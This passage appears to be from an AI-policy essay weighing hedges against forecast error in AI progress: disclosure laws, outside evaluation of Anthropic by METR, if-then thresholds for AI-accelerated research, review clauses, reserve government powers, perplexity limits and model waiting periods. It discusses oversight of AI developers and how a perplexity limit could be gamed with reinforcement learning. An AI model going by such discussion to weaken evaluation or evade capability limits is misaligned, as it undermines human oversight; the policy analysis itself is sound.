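Slowing AI would delay its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. This is also a forecast, so anyone who discounts predictions of catastrophe should be equally sceptical of it. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, getting the next model a few months late may harm patients less than a rule that stops hospitals using the models they already have.

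Restrictions can also concentrate power. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, many products will depend on the same models, and one flaw could expose all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Under such restrictions, only the companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

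Rules can stay in force after the reasons for them no longer hold. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" applies the same rules to software that reads scanned forms as to software that rejects claims. Once companies have organised their products around such a category, some will want to keep it, much as ethanol producers defended their mandate.

However, some of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour could do harm if their view of AI is wrong. They acknowledge that promoting competition through open-weight models would help if AI is an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a change of course would affect only later releases.

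### Six hedges compared

The table applies some of the earlier criteria for lasting harm to six kinds of hedge.

| Hedge | Current example | Reversible? | Who bears the loss? | Useful if AI proves ordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | California's SB 53 | Yes | AI companies, slightly | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | METR at Anthropic | Yes | AI companies, slightly | Yes |
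| If-then commitments | Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Yes | The company, once it meets the condition | Somewhat, and cheap |
| Expiry and review clauses | Yearly review of SB 53's definitions | Yes | Anyone a lapsed rule had protected | Yes |
| Powers prepared in advance | SAFE AI Act draft | Mostly | Taxpayers, and companies if officials misuse them | Partly |
| Limits on capability growth | Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | The rule, but not the lost time | AI companies and people who would have benefited | Only a little |

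### Disclosure and outside evaluation

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 make companies describe their own risks, but someone still has to check the descriptions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey about the use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. Anthropic had supported the state disclosure laws, but in June it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient."

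Publishing all the evidence could speed up the AI race. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, though the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets. Officials could read the evidence in confidence, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

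METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it depended on the company's permission and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law requiring every leading AI company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and the AI Futures Project supports this. Such a law would be a good hedge against forecast error, because if progress slowed, the evaluators would be among the first outsiders to see it and could say that stricter measures were unnecessary.

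### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular step if a particular event occurs. It lets people who disagree about the future agree on what they would do in each case, and it imposes little burden if the event never happens. It works only if someone can tell when the condition has been met.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes *or expects* capabilities improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

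METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this review, thought Anthropic had crossed it.

METR's estimate of 1.9 shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. A rule that required near certainty of a doubling would not have applied, because the confidence interval starts well below 2. A rule based on the best estimate would not have applied either, because 1.9 is just below 2, but a rule that required only that a doubling be plausible would have. London's flood planners had a similar problem, since waiting for a statistically significant rise in barrier closures could have meant acting too late.

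Counting a company's expectations toward the threshold gives an earlier warning but brings back the forecast that the threshold was meant to replace. It also relies heavily on the company's judgement. The company has a reason to deny meeting the threshold, since doing so could bring costly duties, but if it is selling shares it may also want investors to think its progress is fast. An outside evaluator should therefore make the judgement, or at least publish its own.

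### Review clauses and powers held in reserve

An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, while a review clause only requires officials to reconsider it. California's yearly review leaves any change to the legislature, but the European AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold itself. The European approach is faster but gives officials more discretion.

Expiry clauses work better for restrictions than for monitoring. If a limit on training expires, companies can resume work, and officials must make a new case for stopping them. But if evaluators' access expires during a deadlock in Congress, the government could lose its best source of evidence just when it needs it.

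State laws provide another safeguard. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. States could then tighten the rules if the federal law relied on a forecast that understated the risks, but they could not loosen a federal law that was too strict.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that industry and governments "may need the option to buy time", and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. It doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The tools would make a slowdown possible if it were needed later, much like McNamara's spare capacity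 for building missiles kept open the option of building more.

Preparation matters most when the warning is short. Suppose evaluators can give six months' notice of a dangerous ability. A law whose measures take 18 months to start would be a year late even if Congress passed it on the day of the warning. An agency that already had its staff, legal powers and inspection methods might act within weeks.

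Officials could misuse such powers, for example to punish a company they dislike. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training and release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, but through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, given how immature the science of risk assessment is. He still prefers government decisions to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

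### Limits on how fast AI improves

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

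$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th fragment of text before seeing it. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stop improving its model's text prediction at the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at writing software or breaking into networks. The objection seems sound, and fixed compute thresholds have a similar weakness. A limit would need to combine several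 measures, and evaluators would need to be able to add new ones.

Amodei prefers a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly better model, during which the company could not use that model to help build later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

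*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's computer model to estimate how much a waiting period for each new AI model would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing progress might add a year or two, whereas the 60-day wait would add about four months.

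Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Only a month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had interpreted the company's share filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

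Lifland estimates that the six-week delay, during which other research at Anthropic continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also covers only timing, not the value of having better security in place before training begins. All these figures come from the same model of how AI research speeds up, so they could share its errors.

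Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A long pause could do the most good or waste the most, depending on whether Lifland's forecast is right. The case for it also depends on a forecast of how China would respond.

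A waiting period before companies can use a new model in their own research requires less confidence in any forecast. An agency could start with 60 days, then lengthen the wait if evaluators found that AI research was still accelerating, or drop it if progress slowed. If the wait proved unnecessary, a company would have lost two months' use of one model in its research, but it could still have sold that model to customers.
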